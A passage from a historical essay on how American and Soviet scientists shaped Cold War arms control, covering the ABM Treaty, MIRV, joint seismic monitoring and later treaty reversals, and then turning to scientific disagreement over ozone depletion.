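The fullest record of the two groups arguing comes from a meeting in Moscow on 28–30 December 1967, three months after McNamara announced the Sentinel system. Doty brought Wiesner, Ruina, Rathjens, the chemist Franklin Long and Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor and White House consultant. The National Security Archive's *Participants in the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow* lists the Soviet participants and their posts, including those below.

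| Participant | Position |
|---|---|
| Mikhail Millionshchikov | Engineer, vice-president of the Academy of Sciences |
| Lev Artsimovich | Physicist, member of the Academy's governing presidium |
| Pyotr Kapitsa | Physicist, director of the Institute of Physical Problems |
| Anatoly Blagonravov | Aerospace engineer, director of the Institute of Machine Studies |
| Aleksandr Shchukin | Radio engineer, lieutenant general and deputy chief of the Military-Industrial Commission |
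| Vladimir Khvostov | Historian, former adviser to the Foreign Ministry |
| Georgi Arbatov | Political scientist, director of the new USA Institute |

Other men sat at the back without joining the discussion, including a colonel general from the General Staff, the first deputy defence minister and a KGB colonel. The Soviet scientists therefore had to speak in front of people who could end their careers, and the Americans were explaining their theory directly to the Soviet defence establishment.

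Doty opened with the theory of stability. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *U.S.-Soviet Discussions*, he told the group that mutual deterrence was an unpleasant code to live by but had worked. He thought that thin defences would do little harm, but that each government would have to guess whether the other's would stay thin, and would overreact.

Blagonravov disagreed that missile defences drove improvements in offensive missiles. He said everybody would welcome a perfect defence, but since none was possible, one had to ask how an imperfect defence affected the offence. He expected engineers to keep improving missiles' range, accuracy, destructive power and reliability whether or not the other side built interceptors, though he conceded that defences might affect the number of missiles. Shchukin likewise doubted that anti-ballistic missile systems had prompted the development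 of multiple independently targetable warheads. Rathjens replied that the new American multiple-warhead missiles were in fact a response to Soviet interceptors.

Rathjens was right that Pentagon officials justified MIRV as a way to overcome missile defences. But MIRV was also attractive for counterforce, meaning strikes on the other side's nuclear weapons, and the United States kept deploying it after the 1972 treaty had removed most of those defences. In hindsight, Blagonravov's scepticism looks more justified than the Americans conceded.

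Kapitsa raised a different difficulty. Americans had praised the Polaris missile submarine for years because an enemy could not find it, yet they were complaining about Soviet missiles that moved around on land. He asked what the difference was. Rathjens replied that submarines are large enough to count while they are being built. Wiesner added that if a factory turned out mobile missiles like sausages, nobody would be sure how many existed. Their answer is reasonable, but it meant that a weapon now had to be easy to count as well as hard to destroy, and the two requirements often conflict.

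The Americans wanted facts in return and got few. Doty said the United States was open about having roughly 2,200 missiles and bombers, and asked at what level the Soviet Union would stop building. Millionshchikov preferred to speak in more general terms and talked about confidence. Rathjens asked about the Tallinn line, a chain of Soviet defensive sites that might have been meant for bombers, missiles or both, and warned that Washington would assume both. A Soviet scientist who answered him might have revealed a state secret with the General Staff listening. Wiesner said that nobody could base military security on trust alone, and that they should ask how an arrangement could work without trust.

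The Soviet side was most pleased that the American visitors were now willing to limit offensive and defensive weapons together, as Soviet diplomats had long demanded. Khvostov said this was very different from what he had heard at Udaipur, and Millionshchikov was very satisfied with the shift. McNamara had already made the same offer at Glassboro, so the scientists were not the first to bring it. Still, the shift complicates the claim in Peace Magazine's *Pugwash and the Bomb* that the West influenced the East at such meetings more than the East influenced the West. The 1972 agreements limited both kinds of weapon, and on that point the Americans had moved towards the Soviet position.

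Millionshchikov also said it was too early to take the American questions to the government. If he recommended them to a leader, he said, the leader would examine him like a student, and he did not want to be unable to answer. He thought they should find the answers together and perhaps make proposals later.

### The institutes

Arbatov's USA Institute, founded in 1967, and the older Institute of World Economy and International Relations both belonged to the Academy and studied American policy. Their researchers read American journals and congressional hearings and wrote reports for the party leadership. Arbatov, who had worked for the Central Committee, became an adviser to Brezhnev.

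Adler reports that authors at these institutes quoted American opponents of ABM. Soviet authors could not call the interceptors around Moscow a waste of money in print, but they could report that Kennedy's science adviser had said this about American interceptors, and let readers apply the argument to their own. The Senate fight of 1969 damaged the scientists' standing in Washington, but it also put many quotable statements in the public record. The quotations are weak evidence of what these authors believed, since Soviet writers had always enjoyed citing Americans who criticised the Pentagon.

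Shchukin provided a more direct link. When the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks opened in November 1969, he was a member of the Soviet delegation.

### What the ABM Treaty limited

Article I of the ABM Treaty banned missile defence of a country's whole territory. Each side could protect its capital and one field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors at each site. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site per country. The other main rules were meant to stop either side from preparing a larger system in secret.

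- Neither country could develop, test or deploy ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles.
- New early-warning radars had to stand on the edge of the country and face outward, because a large radar in the interior could help to direct interceptors.
- Each government would check compliance with its own satellites and other equipment, and promised not to interfere with the other's.
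- A joint commission would deal with complaints.

The treaty had no end date, but either side could leave with six months' notice if it decided that its supreme interests were in danger.

Kissinger told Congress in June 1972 that a limit on defences "reduces the incentive for continuing deployment of offensive systems" (quoted by the National Security Archive). Ruina had told the Soviets something close to this in 1964. *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), from Kissinger's office, predicted critics would say that the treaty left the United States with a worthless defence of its missiles and a useless defence of Washington. The Soviet Union, however, could keep its existing system around Moscow, which might be of some use against the smaller Chinese, British and French forces. For Soviet planners who still believed in defence, the treaty was therefore more suitable than one might expect.

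### Agreeing on what to prevent

Adler distinguished states that share a purpose, such as saving the ozone layer, from states that agree only on what they must prevent. The United States and the Soviet Union were in the second group. They had opposite aims in most of the world and were arming each other's enemies, but neither wanted a nuclear war or wanted to pay for an arms race that would leave it no safer.

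Such governments need little in common to agree on a treaty. Suppose each would most like to be the only one with a national missile defence, would next prefer that neither has one, then that both do, and would least like to be the only one without. Both then prefer a treaty banning these defences to a race to build them. A Soviet marshal who would love to defend every city and an American professor who thinks that would be a catastrophe can support the same text. But each government must be able to catch cheating in time, because the other would gain by cheating unnoticed. Missile defence suited a treaty in this respect because the large radars took years to build and were visible to satellites.

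A government that cooperates out of a shared fear has no reason to continue once it thinks it can win the race. Such a fear also gives little guidance about what to do next, so the United States and the Soviet Union could sign the ABM Treaty and still be unable to agree on much else.

### Were Soviet leaders persuaded?

Most of the evidence that the Soviets were persuaded comes from people who took part in the talks or were close to them. Von Hippel reported that Artsimovich and Millionshchikov heard the American case and then helped persuade their government to accept it. Physics Today's *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers* describes a 1983 letter in which Soviet scientists recalled that American physicists had convinced senior Soviet physicists in the late 1960s. Millionshchikov claimed in 1972 that Pugwash had examined proposals later used in several treaties, including the ABM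 Treaty. But in December 1967 his colleague Aleksandr Vinogradov had complained that governments had not carried out a single Pugwash proposal. Both men had a motive for their claims, since Millionshchikov was celebrating the scientists and Vinogradov was urging them on.

Soviet diplomats began to use the arms controllers' reasoning. Raymond Garthoff, who served with the American delegation, later published part of the Soviet opening statement at the 1969 talks. In it, the Soviet delegation said that a country attacked first could still deliver a crushing reply, so starting a war would be suicide. This is almost exactly Wohlstetter's definition of second-strike capability. The statement was written for an American audience, but the Soviet leadership must have approved it.

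Evidence from the Soviet military, however, suggests that its leaders did not accept the ideas. In the early 1990s John Hines, Ellis Mishulovich and John Shull interviewed former Soviet officers, officials and weapons designers for the Pentagon. Their 1995 study, *Soviet Intentions 1965–1985*, described a General Staff that prepared to fight a nuclear war and, for much of the period, to strike first if it became certain that an attack was coming. Its officers did not think their own country's vulnerability was a good thing. The interviewees were recalling events up to 30 years old, but they had no obvious reason to make their old plans sound more aggressive to American interviewers.

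According to the same study, the General Staff told the political leaders during an exercise in 1972, the year of the treaty, that an American first strike would kill 80 million Soviet citizens and destroy 85 per cent of industry. General Andrian Danilevich recalled that Brezhnev trembled when he had to press a button to launch missiles with dummy warheads, and kept asking his defence minister whether it was really only an exercise. Brezhnev's fear of nuclear war did not depend on Schelling's ideas. This is the kind of aversion Adler had in mind, and it could coexist with a military doctrine that would have alarmed the arms controllers.

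Soviet leaders also had ordinary reasons to want a treaty, such as recognition as equals, savings and limits on American technology. The timing of their offer to negotiate fits the last reason well. On 24 June 1968 the Senate refused to delay Sentinel, and three days later the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, announced that his government was ready to discuss limits on offensive and defensive weapons. Supporters of missile defence have cited this sequence as proof that the American programme, not American argument, persuaded Soviet leaders. Three days is too short for the vote itself to have produced the decision, but Sentinel had been public since the previous September, and Soviet planners could reasonably have feared that American interceptors would be better than theirs.

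According to the 1983 letter, the Americans had argued that missile defence would not work and that it would stimulate an arms race. Soviet engineers could check the first claim against their own work on the Moscow system. The second depended on how Washington would react, and Blagonravov and Shchukin were still disputing it at the end of 1967. The idea behind both claims was that each country should want the other to be able to retaliate, which no Soviet general is likely to have welcomed. The treaty required agreement on the first claim at most, because a government that doubted its own interceptors and worried about its rival's had nothing to lose by limiting both.

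Later Soviet decisions support this reading. Garwin and a colleague recounted that, around 1980, a Central Committee review rejected a proposal for interceptors in orbit as too costly and too vulnerable. These were engineering objections, unrelated to whether a working defence would be dangerous.

The American scientists probably made Soviet acceptance earlier and easier. They gave well-placed Soviet colleagues a worked-out case against ABM and showed them that serious people in Washington believed it. Without the scientists, cost and fear of American technology might still have produced some agreement, though perhaps a later one with different limits. Historians cannot yet say much more with confidence. In a study of Pugwash, Kraft (2018) noted how little is known about the influence of such cross-border groups.

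### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

In the 1980s, American and Soviet scientists collected evidence together as well as exchanging arguments. In August 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, stopped Soviet underground nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration declined. American opponents of a test ban had long argued that the Soviet Union could cheat by testing in huge caverns, which they said would weaken the seismic signal by a factor of 300.

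*How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*, by von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026), describes what they and their colleagues did. Evgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist who advised Gorbachev, had suggested an independent laboratory to detect nuclear explosions. At a workshop in Moscow in May 1986, Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, proposed joint seismic stations around the main test sites in Kazakhstan and Nevada. Velikhov consulted his colleagues, sought government approval over the weekend and signed an agreement.

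American seismologists reached Kazakhstan on 9 July and began to set up three stations with their Soviet counterparts. They chose instruments that recorded higher frequencies than earthquake researchers normally used, because explosions stand out better at those frequencies. In 1979, a Norwegian array had clearly recorded a half-kiloton test in Kazakhstan at higher frequencies while a distant earthquake dominated the usual ones. The scientists placed the permanent instruments in holes 100 metres deep, away from surface noise. They also set off chemical explosions near the test sites to measure how well the rock carried the signal, and in 1988 the Soviet seismologists did their part of the work in Nevada.

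The debate over missile defence never had evidence of this kind. Both teams could read the same trace and argue about whether it showed an earthquake or a bomb, without first agreeing about deterrence. But in August 1986, only about a month after the equipment arrived, the House of Representatives voted to stop tests above one kiloton if the Soviet Union did the same. The stations could hardly have settled the technical dispute by then, and von Hippel and colleagues credit the vote to the Soviet display of openness. The Senate took another six years to agree.

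The project also depended on Gorbachev. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, whose book *Unarmed Forces* (1999) makes the fullest case for the influence of these contacts, explained why in *The paradox of state strength*. In a centralised state, outsiders and their local allies struggle to get a hearing, but policy can change quickly if the leader listens. When Soviet politics opened up after 1989, the same scientists could speak more freely but achieved less.

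In 1987 Velikhov took a group of Americans, including three members of Congress, to see a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The US government had complained that the radar broke the ABM Treaty because it stood far from the edge of the country. The visitors found that it had no protection against nearby nuclear explosions and that its wavelength was too long for directing interceptors, so it was an early-warning radar, not part of a secret defence. Its location still broke the treaty, and two years later the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted the violation and his government began to tear the radar down.

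## How much the experts changed, and what they failed to stop

In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler treated the arms controllers' ideas as a necessary condition of the ABM Treaty, though not the only one. But other pressures favoured a treaty by 1972. The Soviet Union had roughly caught up in missiles, interceptors were expensive and easy to fool, Americans near the proposed sites had protested, and each government wanted to limit the other's strongest programmes. If those pressures would have produced the same treaty without any theory of stability, Adler gave the experts too much credit.

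### Parity, cost and Congress

Nuclear parity, or rough equality of forces, explains the timing well. A government that is behind has little reason to agree to a freeze, and Kosygin refused to limit defences in 1967, when the Soviet Union was behind. By 1972 the Soviet buildup had turned American superiority into parity, according to the Department of Defense's official history. But parity does not explain why the two governments limited defences so much more tightly than missiles. Two equal powers could instead have followed Brennan's advice and built defences while cutting missiles.

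The cost of missile defence only partly explains why the United States wanted a treaty to limit it. An article in the Washington Times (2000) pointed out that the defence of Moscow had led the United States to aim more missiles at the city. A government that understood how cheaply an attacker could respond could save the money by not building interceptors, with or without a treaty. President Johnson's reason for wanting a treaty was partly domestic. According to the historian John Maurer, in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Johnson wanted to avoid the expense but feared that conservatives would punish him for holding back alone. An agreement with Moscow would have protected him from that, whether or not he believed in strategic stability.

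Maurer also found good evidence that Congress shaped the treaty. Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird, and Laird's deputy, David Packard, expected American electronics and computing to produce far better defences than the Soviet Union could build, and they wanted all 12 Safeguard sites. After the Senate's 50–50 vote in August 1969, they concluded that Congress would not pay for 12. They began to favour a strict treaty that would limit the Soviet Union to two sites, the number Congress had authorised for the United States. In April 1970 the American delegation proposed very low limits, and the Soviets accepted the principle immediately.

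That summer the Senate seemed willing to fund more sites if they defended missile fields, and Laird and Packard regretted the offer. In 1971 their department insisted on four American sites for every Soviet one. Later it proposed thousands of interceptors, placed beside each American silo, while the Soviet Union would keep only its Moscow system. Nixon and Kissinger decided that the Soviets would accept only equal numbers.

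Laird and Packard changed their position whenever their estimate of what Congress would fund changed, and the theory of stability had no visible effect on them. Their opponents, Secretary of State William Rogers and Gerard Smith, who now ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, did follow the theory and thought any missile defence would upset the balance with the Soviet Union. Kissinger was between the two groups. He told Nixon in May 1969 that an agreement could preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best". Smith and Rogers got a treaty with no end date, while Laird and Packard got one site to practise on, permission to keep testing, and a clause that let the United States withdraw.

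Around 1990 the political scientist Steve Weber offered an explanation that gives experts almost no role. He argued that nuclear weapons had changed the structure of world politics. Once each superpower could destroy the other no matter what the other did, neither could safely try to overturn the international system, and both had an interest in maintaining it together. On this account, the two governments would have moved towards something like the ABM Treaty whoever advised them.

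Adler answered that nuclear weapons had this effect only through the way people understood them. The disputes of the 1960s support him. Talensky and Brennan both knew that the two countries could destroy each other, and both still concluded that defences were a good idea. But this shows only that some idea had to connect the weapons to the treaty. Soviet doubts about interceptors might have been enough without the arms controllers' theory.

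In *The Revolution that Failed* (2020), Brendan Green disagrees with both Weber and Adler. He argues that American leaders never accepted mutual vulnerability as permanent, and that they used the talks to shift the competition from missile numbers, which the Soviet Union was increasing faster, to accuracy and electronics, where the United States led. Maurer makes a related case about Nixon and Kissinger in *Competitive Arms Control* (2022).

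The private records of both governments could help decide between these accounts. If the arms controllers' ideas were decisive, we would expect American officials to have worried about Soviet fears of an American attack, and to have been willing to give up weapons in which the United States led. If the search for advantage was decisive, we would expect officials' positions to have followed their estimates of who was ahead. American records contain examples of both. Records of what Soviet leaders told each other between 1967 and 1971 would help more, especially if they show anyone arguing that the American ability to retaliate was good for the Soviet Union too.

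On present evidence, Adler's word "necessary" seems too strong for the 1972 treaty, because parity, Congress and mutual suspicion might have produced some form of it anyway. The word is more plausible for the 1967 American proposal. The United States was then ahead in missiles and could expect to lead in defences too, so a government that cared only about advantage would have had little reason to offer limits on both.

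### Why the 1972 agreements left MIRV alone

MIRV makes a good test because stability and American advantage called for opposite policies. MIRV gives an advantage to whoever fires first, so an arms controller should have wanted a ban. But the United States was years ahead in the technology, and a ban would have given up that lead.

A ban also had to come early, because each government could watch the other's flight tests from a distance, but once a missile had been tested with three warheads, satellites could not show how many each missile in a silo carried. In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging Nixon to seek a mutual halt to testing. Each government then made an offer that suited itself. The American proposal banned tests and deployment but required inspectors on Soviet territory, which Moscow had always refused. The Soviet proposal banned production and deployment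 but allowed tests, so Soviet engineers could have caught up with the Americans. Neither government pressed the matter, and the first Minuteman missiles with MIRV entered service that June.

*Diverting the Arms Race*, a Wilson Center working paper, describes how State Department officials fought for a ban on MIRVs against opponents in the White House and the Pentagon. Nixon and Kissinger hoped MIRVs would restore American superiority, but they misjudged how quickly the Soviet Union would follow.

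Pentagon officials publicly suggested that it was already too late for a ban. John Foster, the head of research, told a House committee in 1969 that the Soviet Union might deploy its triple warhead for the SS-9 without any more flight tests. Krepon, in *Why MIRV?*, judges that those tests were of forerunners to MIRV rather than MIRV itself. In 1972 Laird told senators that he had never "gotten into the semantics" of whether the Soviet warheads were independent. The distinction mattered because three warheads that fall in a cluster threaten separate silos much less than three that can be aimed individually.

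The table shows what followed. The first column of figures comes from *Historical Statistics of the United States Millennial Edition Online* and counts warheads on American long-range missiles, on land and in submarines. The other two columns, from CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, count every nuclear weapon, including bombs and short-range weapons.

| Year | US long-range missile warheads | All US warheads | All Soviet warheads |
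|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 2,726 | 27,342 | 10,538 |
| 1972 | 5,002 | 27,912 | 14,478 |
| 1980 | 7,560 | 24,304 | 30,062 |

The number of American missile warheads nearly tripled in 11 years, although the number of missiles hardly changed. The total stockpile fell over the same period because the armed services retired older weapons, so it is a poor measure of MIRV's effect. Missile warheads matter most to the danger of a first strike.

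Kissinger later defended the 1972 limits in Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control*. He pointed out that they matched the force the Pentagon had chosen long before anyone thought of arms control, and that the United States kept a large lead in warheads. This answers critics who thought Nixon had given too much away, and it also suggests that the United States gave up very little by agreeing to freeze its missiles.

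The American lead in MIRV did not last. Edward Rowny, an Army general who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff at the later talks, recalled that the Minuteman III carried three warheads while the Soviet SS-17 carried four, the SS-19 six and the SS-18 ten. He said that American officials had not worried about Soviet numbers while American missiles were more accurate, but that the Soviet Union caught up in accuracy too. Two hundred SS-18s could deliver 2,000 warheads, almost two for each of the 1,054 American land-based missiles. The Pentagon's historians write that this threat "undermined stability", using the language of the arms controllers.

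At a press briefing in December 1974, Kissinger said he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world" in 1969 and 1970. Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009) calls this the closest he came to second-guessing his record on arms control. Arms Control Wonk (2016) rejects the excuse, arguing that Kissinger and every other important participant had known that warhead numbers would rise sharply. The later post is more convincing because the arithmetic is simple and the Senate had voted on the issue while there was still time.

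The failure to limit MIRV fits Maurer's and Green's accounts better than Weber's or Adler's, though it does not refute Adler, because a necessary condition need not be sufficient. If mutual vulnerability had made the two governments joint caretakers of the system, they should have wanted to limit the weapon that most threatened it. The arms controllers won on missile defence when angry suburban residents, high costs and a reluctant Congress helped their case. MIRV was a cheap way to cover more targets, and it went into existing silos and submarines, so nobody had to accept a new missile site near home.

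Some arms controllers had also made MIRV easier to accept. McNamara's Pentagon had welcomed it as a way to get through Soviet defences and to refuse the Air Force more missiles. It also appeared to strengthen second-strike capability, since 200 surviving missiles with three warheads each can retaliate with 600 warheads instead of 200. An analyst who considered only American retaliation could therefore approve of MIRV and overlook how Soviet planners would view warheads that could destroy their silos.

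### Wilson's case against the arms controllers

Benjamin Wilson's *Strange Stability* argues that this kind of flexibility was typical. In *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were*, a Harvard Gazette interview about the book, Wilson points out that American strategists wanted to protect their retaliatory weapons before they had a theory of stability, so the policy cannot have come from the theory. Later, he says, they applied the idea inconsistently, often to justify policies they preferred for other reasons.

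Wilson's explanation is that the arms controllers represented powerful institutions, including very successful weapons contractors, and that those institutions' interests shaped their arguments. These "R&D elites", as he calls them, might oppose deploying a weapon, but they always wanted more research. The review *Strange Stability* uses the book's name for this position, the "doctrine of development without deployment". A scientist who held it could criticise the Pentagon in public and still help design its next system. Wilson thinks the real loser was disarmament, which the arms controllers called utopian, impossible to verify and destabilising. He grants that these were arguments, but notes that they were very convenient for laboratories that made weapons.

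Deterrence was a borrowed idea too. Wilson traces the noun to an English criminologist of the 1850s. In September 1951 Senator Brien McMahon, who had once led the Justice Department's criminal division, brought it into the nuclear debate to argue for thousands of atomic weapons. Two years later, McMahon's former colleague Gordon Dean used the word to ask how much more hundreds of thousands of bombs would deter than a few thousand. One concept could easily serve different policies, though Dean's question was sensible wherever the word came from.

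The ABM Treaty fits Wilson's argument in one important respect, because it allowed research. An essay in The New York Review of Books describes how designers kept improving the radars, computers and interceptors that the treaty permitted. The military chiefs on both sides encouraged the designers, most of whom needed little urging because their jobs were at risk.

Wilson's argument fits Maurer's account of the negotiations less well. Laird and Packard, who wanted a large missile defence, insisted on keeping a site and the right to test. The officials whose arguments were about stability repeatedly asked for a complete ban on ABM systems, partly because it would also have ended component testing and so made cheating easier to detect. Here the arms controllers' opponents were the ones who supported development without deployment. Smith and Rogers were lawyers, though, and had less reason than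 a weapons scientist to care about keeping laboratories busy.

The arms controllers' support for a nuclear test ban also counts against the idea that their first loyalty was to weapons research. Wiesner and York argued in 1964 that the United States did not need to keep testing warheads, and a complete ban would have taken work away from the weapons laboratories, including the one York had once directed.

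#### The evidence about defence contracts

Wilson is right that many arms controllers earned money from defence work. Bethe, for example, consulted for Avco, which made missile re-entry vehicles. *Strange Stability*, a review in Publishers Weekly, accepts Wilson's claim that such scientists had a financial reason to escalate the arms race. It also repeats his example of a scientist who told a student protester in 1974, "I don't think finding ways of killing people is necessarily bad for society." The remark is ugly, but it is one man's view and doesn't show why he held it.

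The case is weaker for Garwin. Bernstein asked for firm evidence that Garwin, who worked for IBM, had consulted for any outside defence contractor after about 1952, and believed there was none. Bernstein also found mistakes in Wilson's use of documents. In 1960 the President's Science Advisory Committee wrote that there "may be valid arguments" on a question about the Nike Zeus interceptor, but Wilson reported that there were valid arguments. Wilson was also certain that Bethe had recommended $335 million for missile defence that year, but Bernstein thought the documents were ambiguous and that Bethe might have been endorsing a cut of $63 million.

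The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published Wilson's article on the two physicists and also ran replies by von Hippel, the security scholar Herbert Lin and Garwin's son Tom, who called the article "false and incoherent". These critics knew Garwin or admired him, so they are not neutral either. But Bernstein's corrections concern the contents of particular documents, and other historians could check them if Wilson put his copies online, as Bernstein asked.

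Garwin's public opposition probably also reduced his access to the government. In *Richard L. Garwin, 1928-2025*, von Hippel says it was probably a significant reason why Nixon abolished the science advisory committee.

Wohlstetter pointed out in 1963 that both camps took defence money, so contracts cannot explain why one scientist supported Safeguard and another opposed it. Wilson could turn instead to Raskin's wider complaint that hardly anyone in either camp questioned the whole enterprise. This is the strongest part of the book, and Wilson supports it with much better archives than Raskin had. But people without contracts also rejected disarmament, including most voters and nearly all senators. Wilson would need to show that disarmament had a real chance and that the arms controllers spoiled it, which is very hard to show for a policy that no government tried.

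The charge that stability could mean anything is also exaggerated, because people who used the concept consistently opposed large defences of cities for decades, even though they disagreed about silo defences and MIRV. Near the end of the Cold War, more than 20 years after their article against Sentinel, Bethe and Garwin wrote to the leader of two congressional committees to urge "great caution" about any step that might impair the ABM Treaty.

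### The reversals after 1972

According to Cameron, a historian of the ABM Treaty, Thomas Schelling complained in a 1985 article that arms control had "gone off the tracks" soon after its greatest success. Schelling thought the 1972 agreements had served stability well, but that later negotiators cared too much about equal numbers of weapons and too little about whether those weapons could survive an attack.

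The trouble began with a dispute over Soviet intentions. In 1974 Wohlstetter argued that American intelligence had repeatedly underestimated the Soviet missile buildup. Two years later, the director of the CIA, George H. W. Bush, let a panel of outside experts, which became known as Team B, review the agency's evidence. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, chaired the panel, and its members included Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate the ABM Treaty. Team B concluded that Soviet leaders wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war.

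Team B was partly right about Soviet military doctrine, judging by what Soviet officers told Pentagon interviewers in the 1990s. It was much less reliable about weapons. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, roughly twice the number built by then. The panel was also a poor test of expert opinion, because officials had picked people who already thought the CIA was too optimistic.

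#### SALT II

The second round of arms talks, SALT II, might have repaired some of the damage from MIRV. Kissinger recalled in Time's *The Detente Dilemma* that American land-based missiles would be in danger by the early 1980s if the Soviet Union put multiple warheads on all of its own, and that he saw the talks as a chance to postpone that danger. In 1974 the two governments provisionally agreed to let each side put MIRV on up to 1,320 missiles. The ceiling was high, but hawks in the Ford administration and Congress still thought it unacceptable, according to the 2016 Arms Control Wonk post.

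President Carter and Brezhnev signed the SALT II treaty in June 1979. Rowny, who thought the treaty was not in America's interest, retired to oppose it. He and Nitze argued from stability that the large Soviet missiles could destroy the Minuteman force. The failure to ban MIRV had therefore given opponents of arms control a case that arms controllers had to take seriously. In December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and in January 1980 Carter asked the Senate to put off its vote. The Senate never voted, but both governments mostly kept to the limits until 1986, even though Ronald Reagan had called the treaty "fatally flawed" before he became president.

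#### Reagan's missile defence programme

On 23 March 1983 Reagan announced a research programme, later named the Strategic Defense Initiative, that he hoped would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". Teller had encouraged him, but most of Reagan's officials heard of the plan only days before the speech. Reagan's objection to relying on the threat of retaliation was as much moral as technical, so experts could not answer it with calculations about decoys.

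American physicists were less divided over this programme than they had been over Safeguard. In 1987 a panel of the American Physical Society, with some members from the weapons laboratories, found that it would take at least ten years of research to learn whether lasers and particle beams would work. Thousands of university scientists and engineers pledged not to take the programme's money. This counts against the view that scientists follow research funds, though many others did take it.

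The experts' opposition did not stop Reagan from spending billions of dollars on missile defence, but it helped Congress limit how he could use the money. His lawyers claimed in 1985 that the ABM Treaty allowed tests of defences based on new technology. Senators with access to the negotiating record disagreed, and Congress refused to pay for such tests. The Union of Concerned Scientists argues in *Missile Defense* that more than 30 years of effort have achieved little, though it has opposed national missile defence throughout.

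#### Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty

In December 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, and it left in June 2002. He said the treaty prevented the country from defending itself against terrorists and small hostile states. Bush used the withdrawal clause, which Pentagon officials and Kissinger's staff had insisted on during the negotiations under Nixon. The arms controllers and the Soviet delegates had both thought the clause unnecessary. Maurer reads it as part of a bargain between people with different time horizons, in which one side got immediate limits and the other got the chance to escape them later.

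The arms controllers' theory predicted that a national defence would lead the other side to build more missiles. That did not happen at first. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* notes that the United States and Russia quickly negotiated a 2002 treaty that committed each to cut its arsenal to between 1,700 and 2,200 warheads. This was a mild test of the theory, because the planned defence had only a few dozen interceptors and Russia could easily overwhelm it. But the day after the ABM Treaty ended, Russia abandoned START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles. The ban, which the arms controllers had failed to get in 1972, never took effect.

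#### Divided experts or new governments?

The experts' divisions cannot explain the timing of these reversals, because they had disagreed about Soviet intentions and missile defence since the 1950s, both when arms control was advancing and when it was retreating. The largest changes came after elections, when Reagan and George W. Bush appointed people who distrusted negotiated limits. Physicists' fairly broad opposition to Reagan's missile defence programme did not make him drop it.

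A change of government explains only part of the policy reversals. Team B worked under Ford, whose administration was still negotiating, and SALT II failed under Carter, who wanted it. Both administrations were under pressure from critics with expert credentials, and Soviet conduct strengthened the critics' case. Disagreement among experts also made it easier for a new president to reverse policy, because he could always find qualified people to argue for the change. Nitze, who had worked for both sides of the argument, was hard to dismiss.

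*Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019) puts more of the blame on politics. It argues that people who oppose any limit on American power deliberately wore down the expertise and political support that arms control needs. It also criticises experts who still defend arms control only on the technical grounds of strategic stability, because this discourages them from considering other kinds of cooperation. Wilson makes a similar complaint about the 1960s, but he thinks this narrow focus served weapons research, while *Rethinking the Unthinkable* treats it as a mistake that helps opponents of arms control.

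Adler and Haas expected experts' influence to last through the institutions those experts helped create. With the ABM Treaty it lasted about 30 years, including eight under Reagan, who disliked the idea behind the treaty. The limits on missiles and bombers lasted longer, through a series of later treaties that ended when New START expired in 2026. Kroenig and Marine (2026), in *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control*, note that for the first time since the 1970s, no enforceable limits on nuclear arsenals remain. They think agreements between two countries are no longer enough, because China may have 1,500 warheads by 2035. The United States is meanwhile planning a new national missile defence. Lamb and Grego (2026) oppose it in *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous*, and arms controllers were already calling such systems destabilizing in the 1960s.

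## How united the ozone scientists were

Ozone scientists, the usual example of expert consensus, agreed early on that CFCs could destroy ozone. But for a decade they disagreed about how much ozone would disappear and how far to trust the models that predicted the loss. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before anyone had established what caused the hole over Antarctica.

### How CFCs destroy ozone

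CFCs react with hardly anything at ground level. This made them non-toxic and non-flammable, which manufacturers valued, but it also means nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. Over years they drift up into the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine.

A chlorine atom pulls one of the three oxygen atoms off an ozone molecule, forming chlorine monoxide and leaving ordinary oxygen. When the chlorine monoxide meets a loose oxygen atom, the two oxygen atoms pair up, releasing the chlorine to break down more ozone. According to the encyclopedia entry *A Hole in the Sky*, the chlorine from CFCs can destroy thousands of ozone molecules in this way.

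In 1973 Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone, who were studying rocket exhaust, worked out that chlorine could set off a chain reaction that destroys ozone, but they knew of very little chlorine in the stratosphere. Molina and Rowland identified CFCs as a large source in June 1974. Benedick (2005), the former chief American negotiator, stressed in his Senate testimony, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, that nobody had set out to find fault with CFCs.

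### Ten years of changing estimates

It was much harder to say how much ozone the world would lose. The table gives official estimates of the eventual loss if CFC emissions stayed roughly constant.

| Report | Estimated eventual loss of ozone |
|---|---|
| US National Academy of Sciences, 1976 | about 7% (range 2–20%) |
| US National Academy of Sciences, 1979 | 16.5% (range 5–28%) |
| British government, 1979 | 11–16%, depending on the model |
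| US National Academy of Sciences, 1982 | 5–9% |
| US National Academy of Sciences, 1984 | 2–4% |

The estimates changed because chemists kept correcting the speeds of individual reactions, and a few corrections could change a model's result a lot. The expected harm also depended on how fast emissions might grow. In one set of scenarios that Haas cites in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, harm to health was 90 per cent greater if emissions grew by 2.5 per cent a year instead of 1.2 per cent. Compounding helps explain the difference, since after 50 years emissions would be 3.4 times their starting level at the faster rate and 1.8 times at the slower one.

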